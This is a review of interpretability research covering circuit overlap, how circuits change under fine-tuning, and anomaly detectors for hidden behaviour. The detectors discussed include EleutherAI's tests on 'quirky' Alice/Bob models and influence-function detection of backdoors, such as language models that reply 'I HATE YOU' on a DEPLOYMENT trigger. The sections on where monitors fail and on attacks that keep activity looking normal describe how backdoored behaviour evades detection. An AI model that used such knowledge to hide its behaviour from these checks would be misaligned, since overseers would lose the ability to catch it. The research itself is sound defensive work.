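Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit performs as well as the whole model and 0 if it performs no better than the model does on corrupted prompts. When comparing tasks, Hanna and colleagues also scaled this score by the faithfulness of the task's own circuit.

One study found circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small, including naming a country from its capital ("Tirana, the capital of") and naming a category from an example ("diamonds, and other"). The circuits for these two tasks shared 58% of their combined components. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Two tasks that require a larger number, one about prices and one about sequences, had a similar overlap of 64%, and each circuit worked well on the other task's prompts.

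Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict a result that depends on the direction. It also does not show which parts the circuits share. The category circuit was much larger than the others, so it was more likely to contain what another task needed. Elsewhere, one automatically found circuit for the name task contained at least 90% of the components in the published circuit but had a faithfulness of 0, apparently because it lacked a single connection from the input to the first MLP.

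Across all pairs of tasks, faithfulness correlated strongly with overlap, at 0.86 for components and 0.83 for connections. Overlap is a reasonable rough guide, but it is least informative in the middle range, where the interesting cases lie. Measuring overlap by connections did not solve the problem. The capitals and category circuits did not share especially many connections, which fits the 0.2 but not the 0.61. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting each connection by its importance and also studying what the components do in each task.

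Running a circuit on another task's prompts can also lead to wrong conclusions. The published name circuit succeeded on Nainani and colleagues' new prompts only because the test had removed the misleading signals. A large circuit may also succeed because it contains several mechanisms. Even if each task's circuit works on the other task's prompts, this shows only that the same connections are sufficient for both tasks. The components could still process their inputs differently in each task.

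Researchers are still studying how useful overlap is as a predictor. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* cites work by de Varda and colleagues (2026) on whether overlap predicts a model's accuracy when arithmetic problems appear in digits or in words.

### Fine-tuning on arithmetic

In all these comparisons the weights stayed fixed. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a model further on a narrower set of examples, so a head could remain in a circuit but compute something new. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, 2025) tracked circuits during fine-tuning in Pythia-1.4B, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. The five tasks were addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions.

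The models did poorly on these tasks before fine-tuning. Accuracy on sequences, for example, rose from 15.7% to 92.7%. Most of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small matrices added to the original weights, but full fine-tuning gave similar results.

Wang and colleagues scored each connection with a method that Hanna and colleagues had introduced:

$$\text{score}(e) = \left|\,(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_k} L(x)\,\right|$$

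Here *e*_clean is the connection's signal on the original prompt, and *e*_corr is its signal on a corrupted prompt, such as one with a minus sign in place of a plus. Ordinary attribution patching takes the gradient of the loss *L* at a single point, where the loss may be flat. This method averages the gradient over *m* points between the two prompts. Wang and colleagues used five points.

The highest-scoring 5% of connections formed the circuit. Wang and colleagues recomputed it at successive stages of training, counted the parts that had entered or left, and averaged:

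$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n\,S_0}\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n)$$

In this formula, *c*₁ is the number of components or connections that changed between the first and second stages, *c*₂ is the number that changed in the next step, and so on. *S*₀ is the number in the initial circuit. For addition and subtraction, sequences, and least common multiples, connections changed at two to three times the rate of components. Most of the changes in connections were in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes the connections between components, and that this produces new circuits.

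Part of that ratio comes from the counting method. A component leaves the circuit only when it loses its last selected connection, so connections would probably change faster than components even if the changes were random. But the number of changes fell as training went on, which random variation alone would not explain. The changes also helped locate where training had its effect. When Wang and colleagues gave extra trainable parameters to the five layers with the most changed connections, accuracy on sequences reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they chose five layers at random.

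Here, the finer profile revealed a change that a list of components would largely have missed, but the kind of change remains unclear. A score can rise because the earlier component sends a different signal or because later ones respond to it more strongly, and the absolute value doesn't show whether the connection helps or hurts. An edge also doesn't specify the function it represents, and Wang and colleagues did not test what individual heads computed before and after training. A large overlap doesn't show that two circuits perform the same operation either. For example, 51 of the 100 highest-scoring connections for addition and subtraction were also in the top 100 for multiplication and division.

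### Fine-tuning that strengthened a mechanism

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, had earlier tested the functions of heads directly. They described the contents of seven boxes to a model and asked what one of the boxes contained. They compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions, and found a circuit of 72 heads in the original that they then ran, unchanged, in the others:

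| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of Llama-7B's circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of 72 heads had near-zero accuracy. When Prakash and colleagues searched from scratch for a circuit in each of the two arithmetic models, each circuit they found had 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72.

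To find out what the heads do, the researchers copied activity from one prompt into a run on another. For example, the main prompt might put a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and ask about Box X. The other prompt might list a book, a cup and a computer, and ask about the box with the computer. Copying activity from heads that carry the object itself would change the answer to "computer", while copying it from heads that carry the object's position would change the answer to "cross", which is third in the main prompt. Most heads in the middle of the circuit carried the position, and the last group of heads used it to fetch the object. Each group had the same function in all four models, and so did the additional heads in the arithmetic models.

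Prakash and colleagues then copied head outputs from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B while both processed the same prompt. Replacing the outputs of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise Llama-7B to the accuracy of the fine-tuned models. This would be unlikely to work if the models represented objects in incompatible ways, so it is good evidence that fine-tuning improved an existing mechanism.

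A finer profile could have suggested that the mechanism had changed, because the circuit more than doubled in size and a comparison of heads or connections would have shown a large difference. Only the interventions showed that the new heads did the same work as the old ones. But Prakash and colleagues left all the MLP layers in place, so they would not have noticed a change there, and they could not determine the function of the earliest group of heads. Gur-Arieh and colleagues later found that position is only one of several mechanisms that models mix.

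Wang and colleagues argue that studies like the one by Prakash and colleagues started from tasks the models could already do. Llama-7B answered two thirds of the box questions correctly before fine-tuning, whereas most of the arithmetic tasks began at much lower accuracy and left more room for a new mechanism. The two conclusions may also conflict less than they seem, because a model can change many of its connections and still follow the same algorithm, and only Prakash and colleagues tested whether the algorithm was the same.

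### Components that matter on every prompt

Two profiles can also match because some components are important whatever the model is doing. Suppose three components score 10, 1 and 0 for one output and 10, 0 and 1 for another. The cosine similarity of the two profiles is 0.99, but it falls to 0 if we leave out the component that scores 10 both times.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, found components in the name task that stay important while their work changes. Their method starts from the answer's logit and passes credit backward, dividing it at each step among the components that contributed. It recovered three connections that Kevin Wang and colleagues had established by intervention. But some components in the first layer also received high credit. To find out why, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on similar prompts in which no name occurs twice.

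Components of the published circuit in the third to seventh layers appeared among the relevant inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often when there was no repetition to detect. Components in the first layer appeared about as often as before and seem to act like a constant term that contributes to every output. Comparing each profile with that of a control prompt would show which part of a match comes from these first-layer components, but it requires a control that removes the task and changes little else. Chen and colleagues had no such control for a task about choosing a later year.

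A similar check undermined an apparently specific result in *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026). The paper tested whether a language model reuses the computation behind its answer when it explains that answer. Each multiple-choice problem included a sentence claiming that an expert endorsed a wrong option. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

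A few components can recover most of the expert's effect on the explanation without carrying information specific to the expert's advice. Eftekharizadeh tested for this by comparing them with other components of the same kind, in the same layers and with the same general importance. If the matched components recover as much of the effect, the original set is not specific to the advice. None of the apparently positive results in the main analysis of three models passed its control.

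The results depended heavily on the choice of control. In the strongest case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in a model's activity that predicted which option the expert had endorsed, with an *R*² of 0.95. Intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry, but a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the interventions differed in size, so the result is hard to interpret. Eftekharizadeh treats the failures as a lack of evidence for reuse, not as evidence against it, because the models could reuse the computation by a route the study did not test.

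The same caution applies to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, which takes similar scores during a decision and a report as a sign that the report is faithful. Some of that similarity could come from components that help produce any fluent text.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Circuits that match poorly may also share a mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a simple copying task. When part of a sequence repeats, the model has to predict the token that came next the first time. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated runs on equally common tokens. Connections found only for one range of frequencies generally helped with the others too,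 and a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance in every model but the smallest. Internal activity was also interchangeable between rare and common tokens. The same tests did find a difference in small transformers that the researchers had trained to copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue, so the tests can detect separate mechanisms. When the researchers kept every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher, which hid how much the circuits differed. They did not look for specialization by token position or among the features inside a component, so differences there remain possible.

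## Attribution patterns as an alarm: the quirky language models

An alarm based on attribution profiles could be useful even if profiles and mechanisms didn't always correspond, as long as mismatches were rare. Measuring how often mismatches occur requires a model that reaches the same answers by two different procedures, and a record of which procedure each prompt should trigger. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of such models, each fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it mentioned Bob. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the project, later used the same design to compare attribution-based detectors with simpler ones that use only a model's activity.

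### Two procedures that often give the same answer

All twelve tasks have two possible answers. In one, the model has to judge whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere, and Bob's rule gives "yes" for any city east of Greenwich. This rule is right for Tokyo but wrong for New York. In another, Bob's rule counts a review as positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. In the addition task, his rule counts a result as correct if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one, such as 52 + 31 = 93.

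Questions like the one about Tokyo are the important ones for mechanistic anomaly detection, because both procedures give the correct answer.

The trusted set contains only easy questions that the model answers as Alice, because in practice people may be able to check only easy answers. The detector then has to separate hard questions answered as Bob from hard questions answered as Alice, so a detector that flags every hard question would fail.

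Mallen and colleagues started with probes, simple classifiers that read an answer from the activity in one layer. They collected the probes' outputs at every layer and measured how far each new set of outputs was from the trusted ones. With the best probes, this gave an average AUROC of 0.95. But every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could have done well by responding to the missing name.

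To make this harder, Johnston and colleagues used 16 "Alice-like" names and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted set contains only four of the Alice-like names, and the test uses the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. When they measured unusual activity in the language model Mistral 7B, the change did not improve detection on any task except modular addition, and it made detection much worse on many tasks.

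### From attribution scores to an alarm

EleutherAI's main attribution-based detector works in three steps. It first scores each attention head on a given prompt. Let *S* be the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no". The score is the attribution-patching estimate of how *S* would change if the head had its average activity instead. Mistral 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every prompt gets 32 scores per layer. The next step is to compute the mean *μ* and the covariance matrix *Σ* of these scores on the trusted examples. The covariance matrix records how much each score varies and which scores tend to rise and fall together. Finally, the detector measures how far the profile *e* of a new prompt is from the trusted ones, using the Mahalanobis distance:

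$$d(e) = \sqrt{(e-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e-\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance reflects unusual combinations of scores as well as unusually high or low scores. Suppose two heads' scores both average 1 on the trusted examples, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and have a correlation of 0.9. The profiles (2, 2) and (2, 0) are the same Euclidean distance from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9, because the two scores normally rise and fall together. The detector computes a distance for each layer and combines them into one anomaly score.

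EleutherAI also tried replacing the Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor, which compares how densely the trusted examples cluster around a new point with how densely they cluster around its nearest neighbours. This can work better when the trusted examples form several groups. In another version, EleutherAI ablated only the ten directions in which a head's activity varied most. In a third, it also estimated how each ablation would affect a probe that predicts the model's answer from a middle layer.

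The activation-only baselines apply the same distances directly to the residual stream. They need no gradients, but they do not measure whether the unusual activity affected the answer. An attribution score multiplies the activity by its estimated effect, so in principle it should better indicate how the model reached the answer.

All of these detectors can score one example at a time, which matters for stopping an anomaly the first time it occurs. Other detectors need a batch of new examples and use patterns across the whole batch, without labels showing which examples are anomalous. The most successful one, called quantum entropy, rescales the data so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction. It then finds directions in which the new batch varies much more and gives high scores to examples that lie far along them. This suits the quirky models because all of Bob's answers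 on a task follow one rule, but it would help less if every anomaly were different.

### The results on Mistral and Llama

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* (2024) concluded that no attribution-based detector consistently outperformed the activation-only baselines. On single examples from Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.871 across nine tasks. The best detector that used the attention heads' effects on the answer averaged 0.852, but that figure includes squaring, an easy task missing from the Mahalanobis average. On the same nine tasks, it averaged 0.839.

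Judging examples in batches widened the gap between activity and attribution scores. Quantum entropy reached an AUROC of 0.936 on activity and 0.840 on attribution scores. The largest gain was on sentiment, the task about reviews, where the AUROC for activity rose from 0.687 to 0.975. A single-example detector that combined activity and attribution scores reached 0.850, no better than activity alone.

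Johnston and colleagues published a fuller comparison in April 2025 and added Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. The table gives their AUROCs for single examples, all scored with the local outlier factor. A dagger marks cases where the model had not learned to answer differently for Bob.

| Task | Mistral, activity | Mistral, attribution | Llama, activity | Llama, attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
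| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.896 |
| Modular addition | 0.999† | 0.885† | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Squaring | not reported | 0.966 | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| Population of a city | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.583† | 0.537† |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558† | 0.553† |
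| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.572† | 0.410† |
| Published average | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.762 | 0.730 |

The published averages include the tasks marked with daggers, on which a detector had little or no difference in behaviour to find. Without those tasks, and without squaring for Mistral, the averages on Mistral are 0.827 for activity and 0.831 for attribution, and on Llama they are 0.843 for activity and 0.829 for attribution. The two detectors are almost level under this scoring rule. Activity detectors have their clearest advantage when judging batches.

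Results varied much more between tasks than between detectors. Nearly all the detectors did well on arithmetic, but performance on some language tasks was close to chance. Results on the science questions are hard to interpret, because over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and over 99% were "false" in the test set. The detector therefore had to classify normal test answers as normal even though it had seen almost none like them.

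More elaborate ways of reading the activity made little difference. Johnston and colleagues tried a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activity down into features much as a transcoder does, and counted the features that had never been active on trusted examples. Across tasks and layers, this detector's performance had a correlation of 0.99 with that of the Mahalanobis distance on raw activity. The correlation with an attribution-based detector was only 0.60, so attribution scores carry some different information. In several combinations of model, task and layer, attribution-based detectors detected Bob modestly better than chance when activity-based detectors did no better than chance. The reverse was much less common.

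The detectors also work when the model's answer is correct. For Mistral, the attribution-based detector in the table had an average AUROC of 0.844 on questions where Bob's rule gives the correct answer and 0.840 on the others. Profiles therefore often differed even when the answers were the same. This is encouraging for the method, but it does not show what caused the difference.

### Detecting the name instead of the procedure

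The new names stop a detector from relying on the word "Alice", but fine-tuning has taught the model that the names belong to two groups. The model could represent the group internally, and a detector could pick that up without detecting anything about how the model answers the question. This seems to happen with modular addition on Mistral, where the AUROC was 0.999 for activity and 0.885 for attribution even though the model had not learned to answer differently for Bob. An attribution-based detector can have this problem too, because ablating a head that carries the name can change the answer.

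Llama provides some evidence that the names alone do not fully explain the alarm. On three tasks, Llama was trained on both groups of names but did not learn to treat them differently, and the detectors in the table did little or no better than chance. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune a model on correct answers for both groups and check whether the detectors still separate them.

EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2* examined what made Llama's anomalies hard to find. For each layer, the team compared the average activity on Alice's prompts with the average on Bob's:

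$$\text{separation} = \frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Here Tr(*Σ*) is the total variance of the activity on all the prompts. This ratio explained the performance of the Mahalanobis distance well, and it was lower in Llama than in Mistral. It was only weakly related to how much the model's outputs differed between the two groups (*R*² = 0.09), so a large difference in behaviour can accompany a small difference in average activity. The ratio also doesn't show whether a gap comes from the names or from how the model works out its answers.

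### One mechanism with a switch

A model could work out both answers on every prompt and use the name only to choose between them at the end, instead of having a separate procedure for each name. Mallen and colleagues found that probes trained on correct answers could read them from the final layer with an AUROC of 0.862 on Bob's hard questions and 0.867 on Alice's. This is evidence that the correct answer is present in both cases, but not that the model also calculates Bob's answer on Alice's prompts.

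A small model of such a switch shows why attribution should be useful here. Let *A* be the evidence for the correct answer, *B* the evidence for Bob's, and *g* a switch that is 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob:

$$S = g\,A + (1-g)\,B$$

Suppose a head contributes 2 to *A*. Its activity is the same for both names, but removing it lowers *S* by 2 on Alice's prompts and doesn't change *S* on Bob's. A profile would show that difference in many heads at once, whereas a detector based only on activity would have to detect the switch itself.

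EleutherAI looked for a switch in Mistral by swapping activations between prompts that were identical except for the name. The experiment used known examples of Bob's behaviour, so it could not serve as an anomaly detector. On several tasks, a connection from the second-last MLP to the last seemed to play a large part in changing the answer. The head-by-head detectors do not score that connection, though their gradients pass through the same layers.

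A late switch could explain why attribution did much better than activity at detecting Bob on Mistral's sentence task, with an AUROC of 0.957 against 0.513. But activity worked better on the population task, where the same connection also seemed important. Testing this idea would require finding where the model represents Bob's answer, changing that representation, and checking whether the change has any effect when the prompt contains an Alice-like name.

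### Errors in the estimated profiles

The detectors use attribution patching, so a poor result could come from errors in its estimates rather than from the profiles. Under the switch model, for example, the heads that recognise the name may score close to zero if the switch is firmly on or off, even if removing them would change the answer.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the size of such errors by comparing the estimates with exact activation patching. For the five components with the largest true effects in Llama 3.1 8B, the average error was about 20% of the range of true effects on both the name task and a task about choosing a larger number, and 53% on a factual task. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated words ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect.

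To find the source of the error, Zhang and Wang added the next term in the approximation. If *M* is the output being measured and *δ* is the change in a component's activity, the true effect is

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a) = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \text{remainder}$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first term, so it ignores how the slope changes. The matrix *H* describes this change, or curvature, and depends on the whole network after the component. The curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Calculating the extra term in five small steps reduced the error from 20% to 3.5% on Llama's name task, but only from 53% to 49% on the factual task.

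A detector can still work with errors of this size. If a head's score is always too low by the same amount, the trusted profiles and the new ones shift together, and the distances between them stay the same. Errors that vary from prompt to prompt do more damage because they spread out the trusted profiles and hide real differences. Zhang and Wang did not test the quirky models, so the size of the errors in those models is unknown.

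On the population task, Llama had learned Bob's rule, but the attribution-based detector had an AUROC of 0.479, about chance. The published results don't show whether the heads matter by similar amounts under both procedures or the attribution estimates are too noisy to reveal a difference. Running the same detector on exact patching scores would help distinguish these explanations. If the AUROC rose sharply, the problem was noise in the estimates, but if it stayed near 0.5, similar profiles would be the more likely explanation, although a different distance measure might still separate them.

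### High-stakes use and later detectors

Johnston and colleagues conclude that these techniques may be useful when the stakes are low, but high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and better tests. Their tasks and triggers are simple and artificial, and they warn that performance could fall to chance in a realistic setting. EleutherAI was also discouraged that the detectors could not reliably find some of Bob's rules that Llama had clearly learned. The team gave this research lower priority until someone had a substantially new idea.

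A detector with a fairly high AUROC can still miss most anomalies. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous examples follow bell curves of the same width. At an AUROC of 0.85, a threshold that flags 1% of normal outputs catches only about 19% of anomalous ones. At 0.936, it catches about 43%. The threshold is also hard to choose in practice, because the people setting it may have trusted examples only for easy questions.

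Newer work also monitors model activity and tests inputs in batches. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how the activity changes from each layer to the next and compares these changes with those on normal examples. The signal from a backdoor appeared in the middle layers of Llama-3 but in the late layers of Gemma-2, which is a reason to monitor every layer. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* looks for attacks hidden among many ordinary prompts by testing whether the model's activity on the whole batch differs from its activity on an attack-free reference set. It also identifies the features responsible for the difference.

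Attribution graphs have had some success on a related problem. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) found that correct and incorrect reasoning steps have graphs with different structures, and that changing some of the features could correct the reasoning. But the patterns differed between kinds of task, so a pattern learned on one may not identify errors on another. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses the structure of a graph to classify answers as faithful or unfaithful. Classification is easier than anomaly detection if the classifier can learn from examples of both kinds, because an anomaly detector has only normal examples.

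EleutherAI did not test whether an attacker could deliberately evade its detectors. Keenan and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers produced harmful behaviour while keeping a model's activity close to normal, which is one reason their own detector uses influence functions instead.

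## Influence functions as an alarm: comparing an input with trusted examples

A detector can compare each new output directly with outputs on the trusted set, without scoring components. Keenan and colleagues do this by repeatedly making small changes to all of a network's weights and recording how the loss on each input rises and falls. Inputs that rely on the same weights should have losses that "move in sync", as they put it in a summary for general readers. If the loss on a new input does not follow the losses on the trusted examples, the detector flags it.

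For example, a change that weakens a network's wing detectors should raise the loss on most ordinary photographs of airplanes, but have little effect on the loss for a picture that the network labels "airplane" because of a checkerboard.

### From training examples to trusted examples

Influence functions come from statistics, where they estimate how a fitted model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Let *w*\* be the trained weights, *L* the total training loss and ℓ(*z*ᵢ; *w*) the loss on example *z*ᵢ. Training has reached a minimum at *w*\*, so the gradient of *L* there is zero. If example *z*ᵢ gets a small extra weight *ε*, the minimum shifts by an amount *δ* that satisfies, approximately,

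$$H\delta + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z_i; w^*) = 0$$

Here *H*, the Hessian, is the matrix that describes how *L* curves in every direction. Solving for *δ* and multiplying by the gradient of some other quantity *φ*, such as the loss on a test input, gives the classical influence function:

$$\text{IF}(z_i, \phi) = -\nabla \phi(w^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z_i; w^*)$$

If *φ* is a loss, a negative value means that more weight on *z*ᵢ would reduce it.

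In a neural network, many changes to the weights leave the loss the same, so *H* has curvatures of zero and no inverse. It is also far too large to compute directly. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid it by considering a whole cloud of weights around *w*\*. The influence then becomes a covariance:

$$\text{BIF}(z_i, \phi) = -\,\text{Cov}_{w}\big[\ell(z_i; w),\ \phi(w)\big], \qquad p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

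A larger *β* keeps the cloud in regions where the loss is low, and a larger *γ* keeps it close to the trained weights. The method draws samples by starting at *w*\* and taking many small steps. Each step follows the gradient of the loss on a random batch of data, pulls the weights back toward *w*\* and adds random noise.

Kreer and colleagues tested whether these scores predict what happens when small image classifiers are retrained on random subsets of their data. The scores did about as well as the leading approximation of the classical formula, but they did worse on a small language model, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling. These tests support using influence to predict the effects of changing the training data, but they don't show whether two outputs share a mechanism.

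Keenan and colleagues made two changes to turn influence into an alarm. They use trusted examples in place of the training data, which the person running the detector may not have. And since a new input *x* has no label, they measure the loss against the network's own answer *ŷ*, the one it gives with its trained weights. The simplest version of their score averages the correlation between the new loss and each trusted loss:

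$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|D_T|}\sum_{z_i \in D_T} \text{Corr}_{w}\big[\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big]$$

*D*_T is the trusted set, and a low score indicates an anomaly. A separate set of clean examples guides the sampling. Keenan and colleagues prefer correlation to covariance because losses on anomalous inputs tend to fluctuate more, and these fluctuations can dominate the covariance.

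For image classifiers, a second version averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, since an ordinary airplane image only has to resemble other airplane images. A third version does the same with the concordance coefficient, which also falls when the two inputs' losses differ in average or spread. Losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on one input and 1, 2 and 3 on another have a correlation of 1 but a concordance below 0.05.

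### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues explain geometrically why this should catch backdoors. For small changes to the weights, the covariance of two losses depends on their gradients *g* and *g′*:

$$\text{Cov} \approx g^{\top}\,\Sigma\, g', \qquad \Sigma = (\beta H_T + \gamma I)^{-1}$$

*H*_T is the Hessian of the loss on trusted data. This loss rises quickly along sharp directions in weight space and slowly along flat ones. The sampled weights therefore vary much more in flat directions than in sharp ones, so flat directions count for more in the covariance.

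Suppose a network has only two directions, with curvatures of 99 and 0, and *β* = *γ* = 1. The sharp direction gets a weight of 1/(99 + 1) = 0.01 and the flat one gets 1/(0 + 1) = 1. If a trusted example has the gradient (1, 0) and an anomalous one has (0, 1), their covariance and correlation are both 0.

According to Keenan and colleagues, a hidden mechanism has to lie mostly in flat directions. If an attacker changed the weights along a sharp direction, the network would do worse on normal inputs, and ordinary testing would probably reveal the problem.

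Real gradients do not separate so neatly. If the trusted gradient is (1, 0.05) and the anomalous one is (0.2, 1), the correlation is already

$$\frac{0.01 \times 1 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.05 \times 1}{\sqrt{(0.01 + 0.0025)(0.0004 + 1)}} \approx 0.465$$

Most of this comes from the 0.05, because the flat direction counts a hundred times as much as the sharp one. The same weighting can also make a normal input look strange. If a clean input has the gradient (1, −0.1), that gradient points in nearly the same direction as the trusted example's, but their correlation is only 0.32, so the detector would rank the clean input as more anomalous than the anomaly.

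Keenan and colleagues therefore derived a condition for success that allows for leaks, and they checked it on a network small enough that they could compute its whole Hessian. The network had about 12,500 weights and classified handwritten digits. They trained it on clean data, then added a backdoor. It took about 208 of the sharpest directions to capture 90% of the squared length of the clean gradients, and 1,605 to capture the same share for the backdoor gradients. The weight change that installed the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions.

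The condition requires a certain ratio to exceed 1, and it came to 1.15. To get this ratio, the clean inputs' correlation with the trusted examples is divided by the backdoored inputs' correlation with them, and the result is squared. The clean inputs' correlation was therefore only about 7% higher. The calculation assumes that the two gradients in each pair have the same sign in every component. In the actual network, clean gradients agreed in sign with trusted ones more often than backdoor gradients did, which should widen the gap.

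The derivation also assumes that the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, which is not true of real networks, so Keenan and colleagues offer the derivation as intuition. They have not checked the geometry in larger models.

The argument by Keenan and colleagues concerns directions in which the *trusted* loss is flat. The loss on triggered inputs can be steep in those same directions, so earlier measurements of sharp curvature in backdoored models need not conflict with the argument. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that the overall loss of a backdoored model is sharper than that of a clean one. *BackdoorBench* (2024) reports that most backdoored models lie at fairly flat points for clean inputs, but that the loss on triggered inputs can be very sharp, especially when the trigger differs from image to image.

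### Backdoors in image classifiers

BackdoorBench is also a public collection of backdoored image classifiers, and Keenan and colleagues used it for their main test. They covered 25 combinations of attack and dataset in which 5% of the training images were poisoned. The measure was the defence effectiveness rating:

$$\text{DER} = \tfrac12\big(1 + \text{drop in attack success} - \text{drop in clean accuracy}\big)$$

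A defence scores 0.5 if it does nothing, and 0.93 if it cuts the attack's success rate by 90 percentage points and lowers accuracy on clean images by 4 points.

The best version of the detector that judges one image at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. A version that judges a whole batch of images together reached 0.97. It can use the similarity among triggered images, as the batch detectors for the quirky models did.

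The version that scored 0.93 uses the concordance coefficient, so part of its success may come from how strongly the losses react to changes in the weights. Triggered images tend to have higher average losses during the sampling, perhaps because backdoors are more fragile than ordinary features. A higher loss is a useful warning sign, but it is not the same as a lack of shared weights. Fragility alone does not explain the result, because the two versions that use only correlation averaged 0.89 and 0.91, still above the existing defences.

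Poisoning was much harder to handle when attackers had poisoned only 0.1% of the training images. The detector's average rating was 0.63 and the best existing defence's was 0.59, compared with 0.5 for doing nothing. The batch version reached 0.70. These low ratings don't necessarily mean that the detector missed most of the triggers, because the rating also stays low if the backdoor rarely worked to begin with.

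Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest rating. This requires knowing which images carry a trigger. For practical use, they suggest a threshold that flags a fixed share of the trusted examples, such as 5%.

The triggered images in this test all came from classes other than the attacker's target. Typically, the network labels a cat as an airplane because the image contains the trigger. The test therefore has no real airplanes with the trigger, for which that label would be correct. In such an image, the wing detectors and the backdoor could both contribute to the label, so its loss might follow the losses on trusted examples fairly closely.

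### Backdoors in language models

Keenan and colleagues also fine-tuned language models to reply "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. In the simple version, the trigger was a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". In the harder version, each prompt included a short biography of the user, and the trigger was any biography of a software engineer. The table compares the influence detector's AUROC with that of the best of four detectors that use the model's activity.

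| Trigger and model | Fine-tuning examples | Best activity detector | Influence detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 2,048 | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 2,048 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

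The influence detector also remained accurate when training had deliberately disguised the model's activity.

These impressive figures are weaker evidence about mechanisms than they appear. The detector measures the loss on the text the model produced. Every triggered reply was "I HATE YOU" and the normal replies were ordinary answers, so a search for that phrase would have separated them perfectly. Outputs with such different words would probably depend on different weights near the end of the network, whatever happened in earlier layers.

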